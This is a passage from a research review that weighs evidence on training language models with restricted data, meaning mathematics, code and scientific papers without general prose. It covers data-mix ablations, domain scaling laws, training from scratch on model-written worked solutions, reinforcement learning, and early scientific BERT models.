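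Chai and Xiong also found a point beyond which extra compute raised their predicted loss, whether it went to a larger model or more passes over the data. For 0.5 billion unique tokens, the best model had 164 million parameters and made 5.3 passes. For 1 billion tokens, it had 297 million parameters and made 5.6 passes. If the same proportions held for 6 trillion tokens, the best model would have about 1.8 trillion parameters and use between 3 and 4 × 10^26 operations in training, somewhat fewer than Grok 4 used. For 1.4 trillion tokens, the limit would be about 2 × 10^25 operations. These estimates extrapolate from datasets thousands of times smaller, so they are only a rough guide.

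Better training methods could raise the limit considerably. Kim and colleagues studied how best to train a model on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. They found that the best weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, was up to 30 times the usual value. With it, larger models kept improving instead of overfitting. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. Together, these changes did as well as the standard recipe would with 5.17 times as much data, even when that recipe could repeat its data and use a larger model. They predict that the gain persists with larger datasets. If it did, 1.4 trillion tokens would be as useful as about 7 trillion under the standard recipe, though training would take much more compute.

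They also tried the approach on mathematics, training an existing model on repeated passes over 4 billion tokens from a MegaMath collection and averaging several of the resulting models. This beat ordinary continued pretraining on all 73 billion tokens. Other methods have produced smaller gains. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that randomly hides parts of the text during training, and estimate that it helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique data.

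Most of these experiments used ordinary web text, and the results may be worse for restricted training. Chai and Xiong found that more predictable text loses value faster when it is repeated. Code is usually more predictable than prose, and it makes up most of the 6 trillion tokens.

### What stricter exclusions leave

People wrote the papers, most of the code and the web pages that make up most mathematics collections, so a ban on human-generated data would leave almost nothing in the table. Code also contains some information about people. The Stack v3 leaves out GitHub discussions, and a program replaces names and email addresses. But the dataset keeps programmers' comments, and Hugging Face warns that some contain offensive language.

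A ban on text from general models would remove material even from collections that look human-written. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used Phi-4, a general language model, to clean up every page and put its equations into a standard format. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a general model to select and rewrite mathematical web pages for a collection of 67.4 billion tokens. Rewriting can clearly add content from the model, though cleaning arguably adds little. Developers could extract the original pages again without these models, probably with worse results.

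A recent model trained mainly on mathematics has the same problem. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a pretraining collection chosen to minimise non-mathematical content. The collection has 346 billion tokens, of which the model used 236 billion. Web pages make up 35 percent of it, and about 40 percent of that web text is synthetic rewrites. Another 46 percent is problems with solutions, some written by people and some synthetic. The developers wanted the language to be varied enough for the model to understand problems in different styles. The training run for this model of about 1 billion parameters comes to roughly 1.4 × 10^21 operations, thousands of times fewer than one compute-optimal pass over 6 trillion tokens.

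Even the strictest exclusion would allow problems generated by simple programs. K2-V2's mathematics pool includes DM Math, a set of automatically generated questions and answers. Because a program can always produce more of this data, a token count is a poor measure of its supply. The useful amount depends on how soon the model stops learning from new examples.

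## Does ordinary text help a model learn mathematics and programming?

A developer could assemble trillions of tokens of mathematics, code and papers while leaving out ordinary prose. Whether this would make the model worse depends on what it learns from prose that it doesn't learn from technical material. Several groups have varied the training mix and tested the resulting models on mathematics problems and short programs. In their experiments, text that explains technical material helps a great deal. Other prose helps much less, and at a fixed training budget it can lower scores by displacing more useful text.

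### Early experiments with code

OpenAI built Codex by training its general GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) expected the general text to help, because their tests describe each task in English. But models that started from GPT-3 ended up no better than models that hadn't, though they learned faster. The code dataset may have been too large for the general text to improve the final result. That would fit Hernandez and colleagues' finding that general text helps most when Python is scarce. Codex was trained on about seven times as much Python as the largest dataset in that study.

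Training on general text did not substitute for training on code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems written by Chen and colleagues, GPT models without code training solved almost none, while the largest Codex model solved 28.8 percent on the first attempt. GPT-J, a general model with 6 billion parameters whose training data included 8 percent code, did about as well as a Codex model with 300 million parameters.

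Two later comparisons favoured training on general text first. In *Code Llama* (2023), a model trained from scratch finished with the same loss that a model already trained on general text had reached about halfway through. In *Stable Code Technical Report* (2024), the model that started with general text stayed ahead at every equal number of code tokens, although it had also been trained on 3.9 trillion tokens of other text.

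Other researchers have asked the reverse question, which is whether code makes a model better at ordinary reasoning. If it does, different kinds of data may strengthen one another, and removing one could weaken the rest. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained 64 models of 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. One of their best recipes used half code and half text at first, then mostly text. It scored 8.2 percent higher on natural-language reasoning than text alone, and about 4 percent higher on world knowledge. (Most percentages in this section are relative, so a rise from 50 to 54 points counts as 8 percent.)

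A different experiment in the same paper is more informative about restricted training. Six of the smaller models were each trained on 200 billion tokens, with the share of code ranging from 0 to 100 percent. Programming scores rose steadily with the share of code, and the code-only model scored 2.6 times as high as the one with 25 percent code. But the code-only model scored 18.3 percent lower than the text-only model on natural-language reasoning and 86 percent lower on world knowledge, because its training data contained few of the facts needed to answer the questions.

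So removing all the general text did not harm programming, at least when more code replaced it. But the model was small, its training data still included some English in code comments, and the programming tests covered only short functions. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) found a similar split, in which more code improved arithmetic and tasks with formally structured answers but could harm purely linguistic and factual tasks.

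### Taking code or mathematics out of a large corpus

In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed challenge to the idea that code improves reasoning. They built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and divided it into seven domains: web pages, code, text that mixes code with explanation, mathematics, Wikipedia, books, and text in other languages. They counted as code only programs that can run by themselves, with comments and surrounding explanation removed. A notebook that works through a physics calculation in both words and code would go in the mixed domain.

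They then trained mixture-of-experts models from scratch on the full corpus, the corpus without pure code, and the corpus without mathematics. To keep the number of training tokens the same, they replaced the missing domain with more data from the others, in proportion to their size. The published settings are 24,000 training steps of 2,048 sequences each. Covering the corpus once would require sequences of about 200,000 tokens, so the models probably trained on only a small part of it.

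Including pure code lowered the average mathematics score by 14.38 percent. The drop was larger on harder tests, at 22.64 percent on MATH and 47.16 percent on OlympiadBench, while the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, hardly changed. Including mathematics raised the score on competitive programming problems from Codeforces by 37.11 percent, but lowered the score on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a given program will do, by 17.30 percent.

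These figures measure the effect of replacing pure code with more of everything else in the mix, including mathematics. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that code takes up part of the budget that mathematics could use. Some of the 14.38 percent may therefore come from training on less mathematics, which would also happen if any other unhelpful text took up the same space.

They repeated the experiment with smaller mixture-of-experts models and with two ordinary (dense) models. The overall mathematics scores were:

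| Model | Full corpus | Without pure code | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 36.2 | 38.5 | 17.7 |
| 16 experts | 31.6 | 32.9 | 16.0 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 45.1 | 46.6 | 26.7 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 20.1 | 25.1 | 9.7 |

In the first three rows, pure code lowers scores by only 3 to 6 percent. The larger gap in the last row may be an error, since the individual test scores listed for that model average 24.1 with code and 25.4 without.

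Some of the most striking results also fail to repeat. All four of these models did better on OlympiadBench with code than without it, the opposite of the main result. Mathematics raised the 32-expert model's Codeforces score, but the 16-expert and 1-billion-parameter models scored the same with and without it, and the 5-billion-parameter model scored 1.17 with it and 5.85 without. Scores this low depend on a handful of problems, so the 37.11 percent figure is weak evidence. The harm from code is more consistent on a 500-problem version of MATH, where all four models did worse with it.

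The loss from removing mathematics is far larger and appears in every model. Scores fell by 41 to 52 percent, even though web pages, books, code and the mixed domain replaced the missing mathematics. General text evidently can't substitute for it. But neither ablation removed general text, so the study doesn't show what that text contributes to a model that already has plenty of mathematics.

### Explanation mixed with code

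Zhao and colleagues think that earlier studies credited code with benefits that came from written explanations. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, counted Markdown, HTML and CSS as code. Files in these formats often contain ordinary prose, such as tutorials and documentation, with some formatting. They give a model examples of someone stating a problem, reasoning about it in words and then writing a formula or a program. A bare program usually contains only the last step.

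This is plausible, but the main ablation doesn't test it directly, because it removed pure code and kept the mixed text. A further experiment on mathematics gives better evidence. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish code from ordinary web text, then used it to find mathematical passages with a similarly orderly layout. The selected passages were about five times as long as typical ones in the collection and had more derivation steps. The team replaced other mathematical text with them, so the total share of mathematics stayed the same.

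Average mathematics scores rose by 17.56 percent and OlympiadBench scores by 47.78 percent. GSM8K scores fell by 6.29 percent, perhaps because a simple word problem doesn't need a long formal derivation. Programming scores fell by only about 1 percent. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of layout from that of length or quality, so it shows only that long, well-organised worked mathematics is more useful for hard problems than the average mathematical page.

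In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 3,331 experiments in which they fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on altered programming answers. For instance, they renamed the variables, scrambled the comments or rewrote the program as a flowchart. Pseudocode and flowcharts could help as much as real code, although a computer can't run them. Damaging the code's structure hurt performance more than damaging its meaning. However, the models had all completed ordinary pretraining, which they might have needed to interpret a flowchart.

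Worked solutions also seem to help from the beginning of training. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) describes 150-million-parameter models trained on mathematical web pages and a fixed number of worked solutions. Only the point at which the solutions entered the mix varied, and loss on GSM8K was higher the later they entered.

Aryabumi and colleagues got mixed results when they replaced 15 percent of a code-only mix with discussions of software problems, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and notebooks that combine code with notes. Natural-language reasoning improved by 6.3 percent, but programming scores fell by 9.4 percent. They attribute the drop to testing only in Python, some of which the added material had displaced. Replacing 10 percent of the code with verified Python exercises raised programming scores by 44.9 percent. Explanation may be valuable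 for reasoning, but good examples of what a narrow test requires can do more to raise scores on that test.

### Patterns across 52 open models

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, estimated the value of each kind of text from models that already existed. They collected 52 open models of 70 million to 20 billion parameters and sorted the training data into eight domains: books, code, encyclopedias, legal text, mathematics, questions and answers, science, and web pages. For each of 11 tests, they fitted an extended version of the usual scaling law:

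L = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) · ∏ (u_k·D)^(−γ_k·u_k)

- u_k is the share of training tokens from domain k, so u_k·D is the number of tokens from it.
- γ_k is the coefficient for that domain on the test in question.
- The symbol ∏ means that the factors for all eight domains are multiplied together.

A positive coefficient means that a domain reduces the loss faster than an average token would, and a negative one means more slowly. Suppose a model trains on 100 billion tokens, 5 percent of them mathematics. With a coefficient of 1.34, the factor for mathematics is (5 × 10^9)^(−1.34 × 0.05), or about 0.22. The data term is then less than a quarter of what it would be with a coefficient of zero. Hamidieh and colleagues first converted each test's results into ranks and placed them on a bell curve, so this calculation doesn't predict the actual loss.

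On HumanEval, the coefficient was 0.47 for code and 1.34 for mathematics. On MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, the coefficients were 0.59 and 1.44. Books and encyclopedias had clearly negative coefficients on both tests. Among models held out of the fit, the ordinary scaling law explained 41 percent of the variation on HumanEval, and a law extended to include the data mix explained 92 percent. In a separate fit, removing code reduced the data exponent on HumanEval from 0.45 to 0.18, so the loss from leaving code out might grow with scale.

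A second version of the law adds a bonus when two domains occur together, limited by the scarcer of the two. The largest bonuses were for code with science (2.55) and code with mathematics (2.40), while mathematics with books had a negative value. These results are encouraging for restricted training, which would keep code, science and mathematics. The pairs with the largest bonuses aren't unusually similar in subject matter. By one measure of text similarity, web pages and books are closer to each other than code is to science, yet they gain no bonus. Questions and answers with web pages also had a strong bonus, which restricted training would lose.

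Hamidieh and colleagues describe all these coefficients as associations. They didn't choose the training data of the 52 models, which also differ in age, design and developer. Thirty of the models come from a project that deliberately removed code, mathematics or Reddit posts from some mixes. But across the whole set, two patterns account for 95 percent of the variation in the mix. One is mostly the share of code. In the other, the shares of books, science and legal text rise and fall together, partly because 13 of the models trained on the Pile, which has a lot of all three. It is therefore hard to attribute a poor score to books in particular. The fit even associates scientific text with worse performance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. That seems more likely to reflect something else about the models than any harm from training on scientific text.

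Mathematics never made up more than a few percent of any mix, so its large coefficient is a poor guide to how a model trained mostly on mathematics would perform.

To test their estimates, Hamidieh and colleagues trained small models on mixes that the law predicted would be best or worst for a given test, and on a balanced mix with equal amounts of every domain. For HumanEval, the predicted best mix emphasised mathematics and code, and the predicted worst emphasised domains such as books and encyclopedias. They report loss on the correct answers in bits per byte, so lower is better.

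| Test | Parameters | Balanced mix | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 30 million | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K | 30 million | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| GSM8K | 150 million | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |

The predicted best mix beat the predicted worst on every test, including one of following instructions that the table leaves out. Since only the data differed, these runs show that the choice of mix caused the difference in scores. They don't confirm the coefficient for any single domain, because each mix changed several domains at once. The predicted ranking was also imperfect, since the larger model did better on GSM8K with the predicted worst mix than with the balanced one. The models trained on at most 5 billion tokens, far too few for them to learn to solve many of these problems.

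### Can prose without mathematics help?

A small experiment from Princeton isolates the effect of ordinary language more cleanly. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a model that had learned arithmetic without zero could work out how zero behaves. They converted most numerals in a large collection of web pages into words, removed any page that still contained mathematical symbols, and trained a 124-million-parameter model on the rest. A second model of the same size had no language training.

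Both models then learned from 10,000 sums such as 4+9−8+8=13. Zero could appear as the last digit of an answer like 10, but never as a number on its own. Neither model could solve problems like 2+6+0 after this training. When Zeng and colleagues added some examples with zero, both models improved, but the model with language training needed 48.5 percent fewer of these examples than the other model to reach the same accuracy (95% interval 41.2 to 55.9 percent). With 64 examples, the language-trained model solved over 60 percent of the test problems.

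Text with almost no mathematical notation can therefore prepare a model for arithmetic. It's less clear whether the text's meaning was responsible. The pages still contained number words, and perhaps discussions of having nothing. Long training on any structured sequences might also have put the network in a better starting state, and the study didn't include a model pretrained on something else, such as code, for comparison.

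The saving also required language training on about 48 billion tokens, whereas the experiment used at most 1,024 examples with zero, which a program can generate easily. Halving the number of examples needed would matter little to a developer with an unlimited supply of exercises. It would matter more in a science where each new example requires a laboratory experiment, if the benefit carried over.

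### Training without web pages

Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, come closer to removing general text from an ordinary language model's training data. Their dataset combines web pages, selected sources such as papers, code and encyclopedias, and a large amount of instructions, worked reasoning and mathematics. They trained on about 100 billion tokens of each of three versions: the full mix, the mix without web pages, and the mix without the instructions and mathematics.

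| Training mix | GSM8K (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 47 | 34 |
| Without web pages | 41 | 33 |
| Without instructions and mathematics | 3 | 14 |

Web pages added 6 points to the mathematics score and 1 to the programming score, while the instructions, worked reasoning and mathematics added 44 and 20. A model of 1.7 billion parameters trained only on educational web pages, for a trillion tokens, scored 3 percent on GSM8K (mathematics) and zero on MBPP (programming). A model of the same design scored 53 and 38 percent after 300 billion tokens of the full mix.

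These results don't show that a model can learn mathematics and programming without general text. The mix without web pages still had encyclopedias, news and video transcripts. The instructions also included the training questions from GSM8K, which closely resemble the test questions. And other language models wrote many of the instructions and solutions, so general text still influenced the training indirectly.

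Developers who want a strong specialist model still tend to include some ordinary text. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) compares three training mixes for a coding model with 7 billion parameters. A mix of 70 percent code, 20 percent text and 10 percent mathematics beat both pure code and a mix with 85 percent code. The report suggests that text and mathematics may improve programming only once the mix contains enough of them. Since both increased together, the comparison can't show which one helped.

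It's also doubtful that the pure-code model had never been trained on general text. It scored 58.3 percent on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday situations continue, where guessing would score 25 percent. That suggests it started from a general model. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a search for the best data mix for a model focused on mathematics and on finding information online. Web pages remained the largest source in both training stages, but that may be because they help with finding information online rather than with mathematics.

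The evidence here is strongest for explanatory technical prose, such as worked solutions, derivations, and programs with a discussion of how they work. The mildest form of restricted training could keep much of this material. The case for the rest of general data is weaker. No experiment here isolates fiction, news or conversation, but the broader categories that contain them have small or negative effects on mathematics and programming. Those categories also include tutorials and textbooks, so removing a whole category might discard useful material that a more careful filter would keep.

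None of these studies removes all general prose at anything close to the scale of Zhao and colleagues' corpus. Aryabumi and colleagues came closest, training a code-only model with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens.

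## Can a model learn to reason without general pretraining?

Aryabumi and colleagues tested their code-only model on writing short functions, which takes little reasoning. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) tested models on much harder problems from mathematics and programming contests. They trained these models from random weights, without pretraining, on worked solutions to contest problems. The models solved between a quarter and a half of the test problems. Models that were first pretrained on 18 trillion tokens scored 9 to 21 percentage points higher.

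### Training on worked solutions alone

Hassid and colleagues used the design of Qwen2.5, a family of general models from Alibaba, in four sizes. They trained each model for about 100 billion tokens on either 3.2 million solutions to mathematics problems or 2.6 million solutions to programming problems, each with a long reasoning trace.

They compared three starting points: random weights, the finished Qwen2.5 base model, and a model trained on only 10 billion tokens of filtered web pages. The table gives the average share of correct answers over ten attempts per problem. The mathematics column covers 120 problems from four American contests held in 2024 and 2025, and the code column 327 problems from LiveCodeBench V5.

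| Parameters | Starting point | Competition mathematics (%) | LiveCodeBench V5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Random weights | 24.7 | 35.0 |
| | 10 billion tokens of web text | 18.8 | 29.7 |
| | Qwen2.5 base | 38.8 | 49.2 |
| 3 billion | Random weights | 24.9 | 41.5 |
| | 10 billion tokens of web text | 30.1 | 41.6 |
| | Qwen2.5 base | 45.9 | 55.6 |
| 7 billion | Random weights | 27.1 | 44.4 |
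| | 10 billion tokens of web text | 39.2 | 52.3 |
| | Qwen2.5 base | 47.9 | 58.7 |
| 14 billion | Random weights | 29.0 | 51.0 |
| | 10 billion tokens of web text | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| | Qwen2.5 base | 44.8 | 60.3 |

The gap between random weights and the full base model doesn't grow steadily with size. In mathematics it is 14, 21, 21 and 16 points from the smallest model to the largest, though with only 120 problems, differences of a few points mean little. In code it is 14 points for the three smaller models and 9 for the largest.

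The comparisons did not use equal compute, because the models that started from Qwen2.5 had trained on about 180 times as many tokens as those that started from random weights. Some of their advantage must come from the extra training itself, and a developer with a large budget could spend it on more scientific text. The larger models that started from random weights also had little data for their size. At 14 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens is about 7 per parameter, a third of the compute-optimal ratio.

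Comparing models of different sizes gives a rough idea of how much pretraining helps. On code, the 14-billion-parameter model trained from scratch slightly beat the 1.5-billion-parameter model with full pretraining, 51.0 to 49.2 percent. The larger model used about a nineteenth of the training compute by the 6ND rule, but it takes nine times as much compute to run. In mathematics, no model trained from scratch matched even the smallest pretrained one.

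The 14-billion-parameter base model, which had general pretraining but no training on the solutions, did even worse. It solved under 5 percent of the competition mathematics problems and under 9 percent of the programming problems, even when Hassid and colleagues accepted loosely formatted answers. This is a harsh test for a base model, because it hasn't learned to answer questions in a set form.

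### Why a little web text helps

The 10 billion tokens of web text, less than a thousandth of Qwen2.5's pretraining data, closed 25 to 84 percent of the gap to the full base model in most configurations. The effect was largest in competition mathematics at 14 billion parameters, where the score rose from 29.0 to 42.2 percent, compared with 44.8 percent for the full base model.

Some smaller models were exceptions. Starting with web text lowered every score at 1.5 billion parameters and made almost no difference to code scores at 3 billion. This resembles the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw when small models had plenty of target data, though they saw it in far smaller models.

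Hassid and colleagues suggest that the web text provides better starting weights and a basic grasp of language, rather than knowledge of mathematics or programming. If they are right, restricted training might need very little general data, or could get the same benefit from something else. But they didn't test replacing the web text with 10 billion tokens of scientific papers, code or extra worked solutions, and some of the web pages probably contained mathematics and code.

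Other experiments suggest that good starting weights don't have to come from human writing. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models of up to 1.3 billion parameters trained first on sequences from simple algorithms, which made up 0.1 to 0.3 percent of training, and then on ordinary data. The models needed 55 percent of the usual data to reach the same loss on web text, 67 percent on code and 86 percent on mathematics. The benefit was smallest in mathematics, where Hassid and colleagues saw the largest gain from web text.

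*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each model first trained on about a billion tokens of interleaved brackets, in which every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. For a 3-billion-parameter model then trained on a mostly web-based corpus, this saved at least 21 billion tokens of later training. An equally long warm-up on ordinary text did almost nothing. The bracket task seems to help a model find and reuse information from much earlier in a text, which is also useful in a long proof or program.

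When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the web text and kept only code and mathematics, the average gain from the bracket warm-up fell from 1.9 points to 0.2. Their tests covered reading comprehension, school science and common sense, and a model trained only on code and mathematics would do poorly on these with or without the warm-up. They didn't test whether the warm-up made the model better at mathematics or programming, so the drop is limited evidence against restricted training.

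### How narrow are these skills?

The models trained on mathematics solved essentially no programming problems, and those trained on code solved essentially no mathematics problems. Full pretraining didn't prevent this. After training on code, the 14-billion-parameter model that started from Qwen2.5 scored 0.1 percent on the 500-problem version of MATH. The base model had scored 13.6 percent under strict formatting rules and 56.5 percent under looser ones.

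Format may explain some of this failure. A model that has read 100 billion tokens of programming solutions may answer a mathematics question with a program, and a strict grader would mark that wrong. A developer could also train on both fields together, as most do, but Hassid and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

Contest problems also need little knowledge of the world, as Hassid and colleagues acknowledge, but a chemistry question may depend on a fact that reasoning can't supply. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* describes a controlled version of this problem, in which models were trained on individual facts and on traces that chained some of those facts together. The traces taught the models to combine steps, but the models needed the individual examples to learn facts that never appeared in a trace. A model trained only on worked solutions may therefore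 reason well and still lack the facts for a new problem.

It is also unclear how new the test problems were. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) examines training examples that pose the same task as a test question in different words. The researchers found at least one such example in Olmo 3's training data for 76 percent of the problems in a Codeforces test. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the matches. They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning test. Its score on the other half rose by about 20 points, but its score on a related test didn't improve.

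The collections that Hassid and colleagues used had stricter filters. For the code collection, *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (Ahmad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) searched for questions similar in meaning to test questions, used a language model to judge the matches, and removed 674 of about 35,000 questions. But the remaining questions include thousands from AtCoder and LeetCode, the contest sites that supply most of LiveCodeBench. The scores are good evidence that a model can solve new problems of a familiar kind without general pretraining, but much weaker evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar kind.

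### Who wrote the solutions?

General models wrote nearly everything that the models trained from scratch learned from. The mathematics collection, described in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025), contains 540,000 problems from an online forum. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2.7 million of the solutions and QwQ-32B wrote the other 0.5 million. A third general model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, extracted the problems from forum posts and turned 260,000 proof questions into questions with a definite answer. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote all the programming solutions.

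DeepSeek-R1 itself started from a general base model trained mainly on English and Chinese. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its developers then trained it on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking. The models trained from scratch picked up this conversational style. One of them begins its reply to a contest problem about number bases with "Okay, let's see" and later stops to check its answer.

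The experiment therefore shows that a model can do without general pretraining if a generally pretrained model has already written clear solutions for it to learn from. The training set would satisfy a ban on general data, but not a ban on text from models trained on such data. Hassid and colleagues also kept Qwen2.5's tokenizer, whose vocabulary comes from general text, though this probably matters little.

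### Why reinforcement learning needs a head start

A developer who couldn't use these solutions might hope a model would discover its own through reinforcement learning. The usual method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem. A program gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If every answer fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

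Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem and writes G answers. The chance that they all fail is

(1 − p)^G

If a model has a 10 percent success rate and gives eight answers, all eight are wrong 43 percent of the time. With a success rate of 0.1 percent, all eight are wrong more than 99 percent of the time. A model with random weights succeeds far less often. Even in a chess notation with 81 tokens and four tokens per move, it would produce a particular move about once in 43 million attempts.

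Reinforcement learning can fail even if the starting model occasionally succeeds. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the correct answer. If the starting model chooses the correct step too rarely, training strengthens the faulty reasoning and gets stuck there.

Reinforcement learning requires a reasonable success rate. Hassid and colleagues conclude that it requires pretraining, but their own models trained from scratch already had such a success rate. Other kinds of data can also provide one. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models entirely on arithmetic problems that a program generated and put into short stories. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to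 solve longer problems than any in pretraining, as long as the practice problems were only slightly too hard for them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much exposure a model needs to a new kind of story before reinforcement learning can carry the skill over to it. Reinforcement learning failed when simple problems with that story made up 0 or 0.1 percent of pretraining, but succeeded at 1 percent, even on problems with 20 operations. So a restricted model might need only a little material from each field it is meant to work in, but it would need some. The stories used English templates, though, and the arithmetic was much simpler than real scientific work.

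*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested how early in pretraining reinforcement learning can improve an ordinary language model's reasoning. The model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on a mix that was mostly web text and one fifth mathematics. After 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised its score on school word problems from about 2 to 18 percent, although some runs failed at this stage. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times larger did. This favours a technical data mix, but all the models were also trained on general text.

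### Does reinforcement learning close the gap?

A model without general pretraining might start behind and then catch up through practice. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study how a model's starting point affects its later progress. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. The models saw only chess moves, with no general data at any stage.

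Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they found that

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

- R is the share of puzzles the model solves on the first attempt.
- L is its loss on held-out games after pretraining, and f(L) is higher when the loss is lower.
- C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount.
- g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. It depends on the number of parameters N and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens T.

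Ranking the models by pretraining loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their later puzzle scores. The rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as the amount of reinforcement learning increased (1 would be a perfect match). Models with more pretraining also improved faster, so reinforcement learning widened their advantage within the range studied. The formula stops working once a model has solved most of the puzzles, so weaker models might still catch up on easy tasks.

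Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, which they trained on up to 200 billion tokens. Mathematical web pages supplied 70 percent of the tokens, and the collection for Olmo 3's middle stage of training supplied the other 30 percent. They varied the length of pretraining but not the mix of data, so the result doesn't show how much the general text contributed.

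For restricted training, it matters that L measures loss in the target field. If leaving out general text raises a model's loss on scientific text, reinforcement learning is unlikely to make up the difference. These results give no reason to expect a further penalty if a developer can reach the same loss with scientific text alone, but nobody has directly compared models trained with and without general text at the same loss.

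### Moving reasoning data into pretraining

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) examines whether worked reasoning is more useful in pretraining than afterwards. The team, led from NVIDIA, trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens. The baseline used a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other models, the team replaced a fifth of this corpus with questions and worked answers, mostly in mathematics, code and science.

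The team then fine-tuned all the models on worked solutions and applied reinforcement learning to the baseline and the strongest alternative. The baseline averaged 37.9 percent on eight tests of mathematics, science and code, while the model with early reasoning data averaged 56.7 percent. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, they scored 12.3 and 45.2 percent. After fine-tuning alone, the baseline scored below even the weakest of the other models when its fine-tuning data was doubled.

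Akter and colleagues conclude that later training can't replace early exposure to reasoning. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because reasoning data made up a fifth of the early-exposure model's pretraining, or 200 billion tokens, and the baseline never received that much at any stage. Part of the baseline's deficit may come from the amount of data rather than the timing. Developers have since adopted early exposure anyway. NVIDIA, for example, included fine-tuning examples in the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Nano.

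Every model in this experiment kept at least 80 percent of the general corpus, so the experiment doesn't test restricted training directly. But its baseline can be compared with the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Hassid and colleagues trained from random weights. That model scored 42.7 percent on AIME 2024, more than three times the baseline's score, after training on about a tenth as many tokens. It had the advantage of training only on mathematics, and the two teams used different solutions and test settings. Even so, a large supply of worked solutions appears to help more with contest mathematics than a trillion tokens of a general mix.

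## Should a scientific language model start from a general one?

Hassid and colleagues trained a scientific model from random weights, but few developers do. It is usually easier to download a finished general model and continue its pretraining on papers, code or proofs. A developer with a larger budget can also mix the field's data into a general training run from the beginning. Both options train the model on general text, so restricted training rules them out and leaves only training from scratch on the field's data.

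To measure what general text contributes, a comparison has to include the cost of training the downloaded model, even though someone else paid it.

### Early models trained only on papers

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a network of about 100 million parameters that learned to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia and books. Researchers fine-tune it to label text rather than write it, for example to mark every drug name in an abstract.

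Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) trained SciBERT, a model with BERT's design, on 1.14 million papers, 82 percent biomedical and the rest from computer science. The papers contained 3.17 billion tokens, close to the 3.3 billion used for BERT. SciBERT averaged 79.3 on scientific labelling tasks, compared with 77.2 for BERT. (The scores are mostly F1, which penalises both missed and false labels.) They also continued training BERT itself on the same papers, and this version scored 0.6 points lower than the one trained from scratch. But the two versions used different vocabularies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of BERT's general text.

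Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, came closer to isolating it. Their model, PubMedBERT, trained on 14 million abstracts from the biomedical database PubMed and nothing else. They compared four recipes on 13 biomedical datasets:

| Training text | Vocabulary | Compute | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, then PubMed | General | Full | 80.3 |
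| General, then PubMed | PubMed | Full | 80.0 |
| PubMed only | PubMed | Half | 80.2 |
| PubMed only | PubMed | Full | 81.2 |

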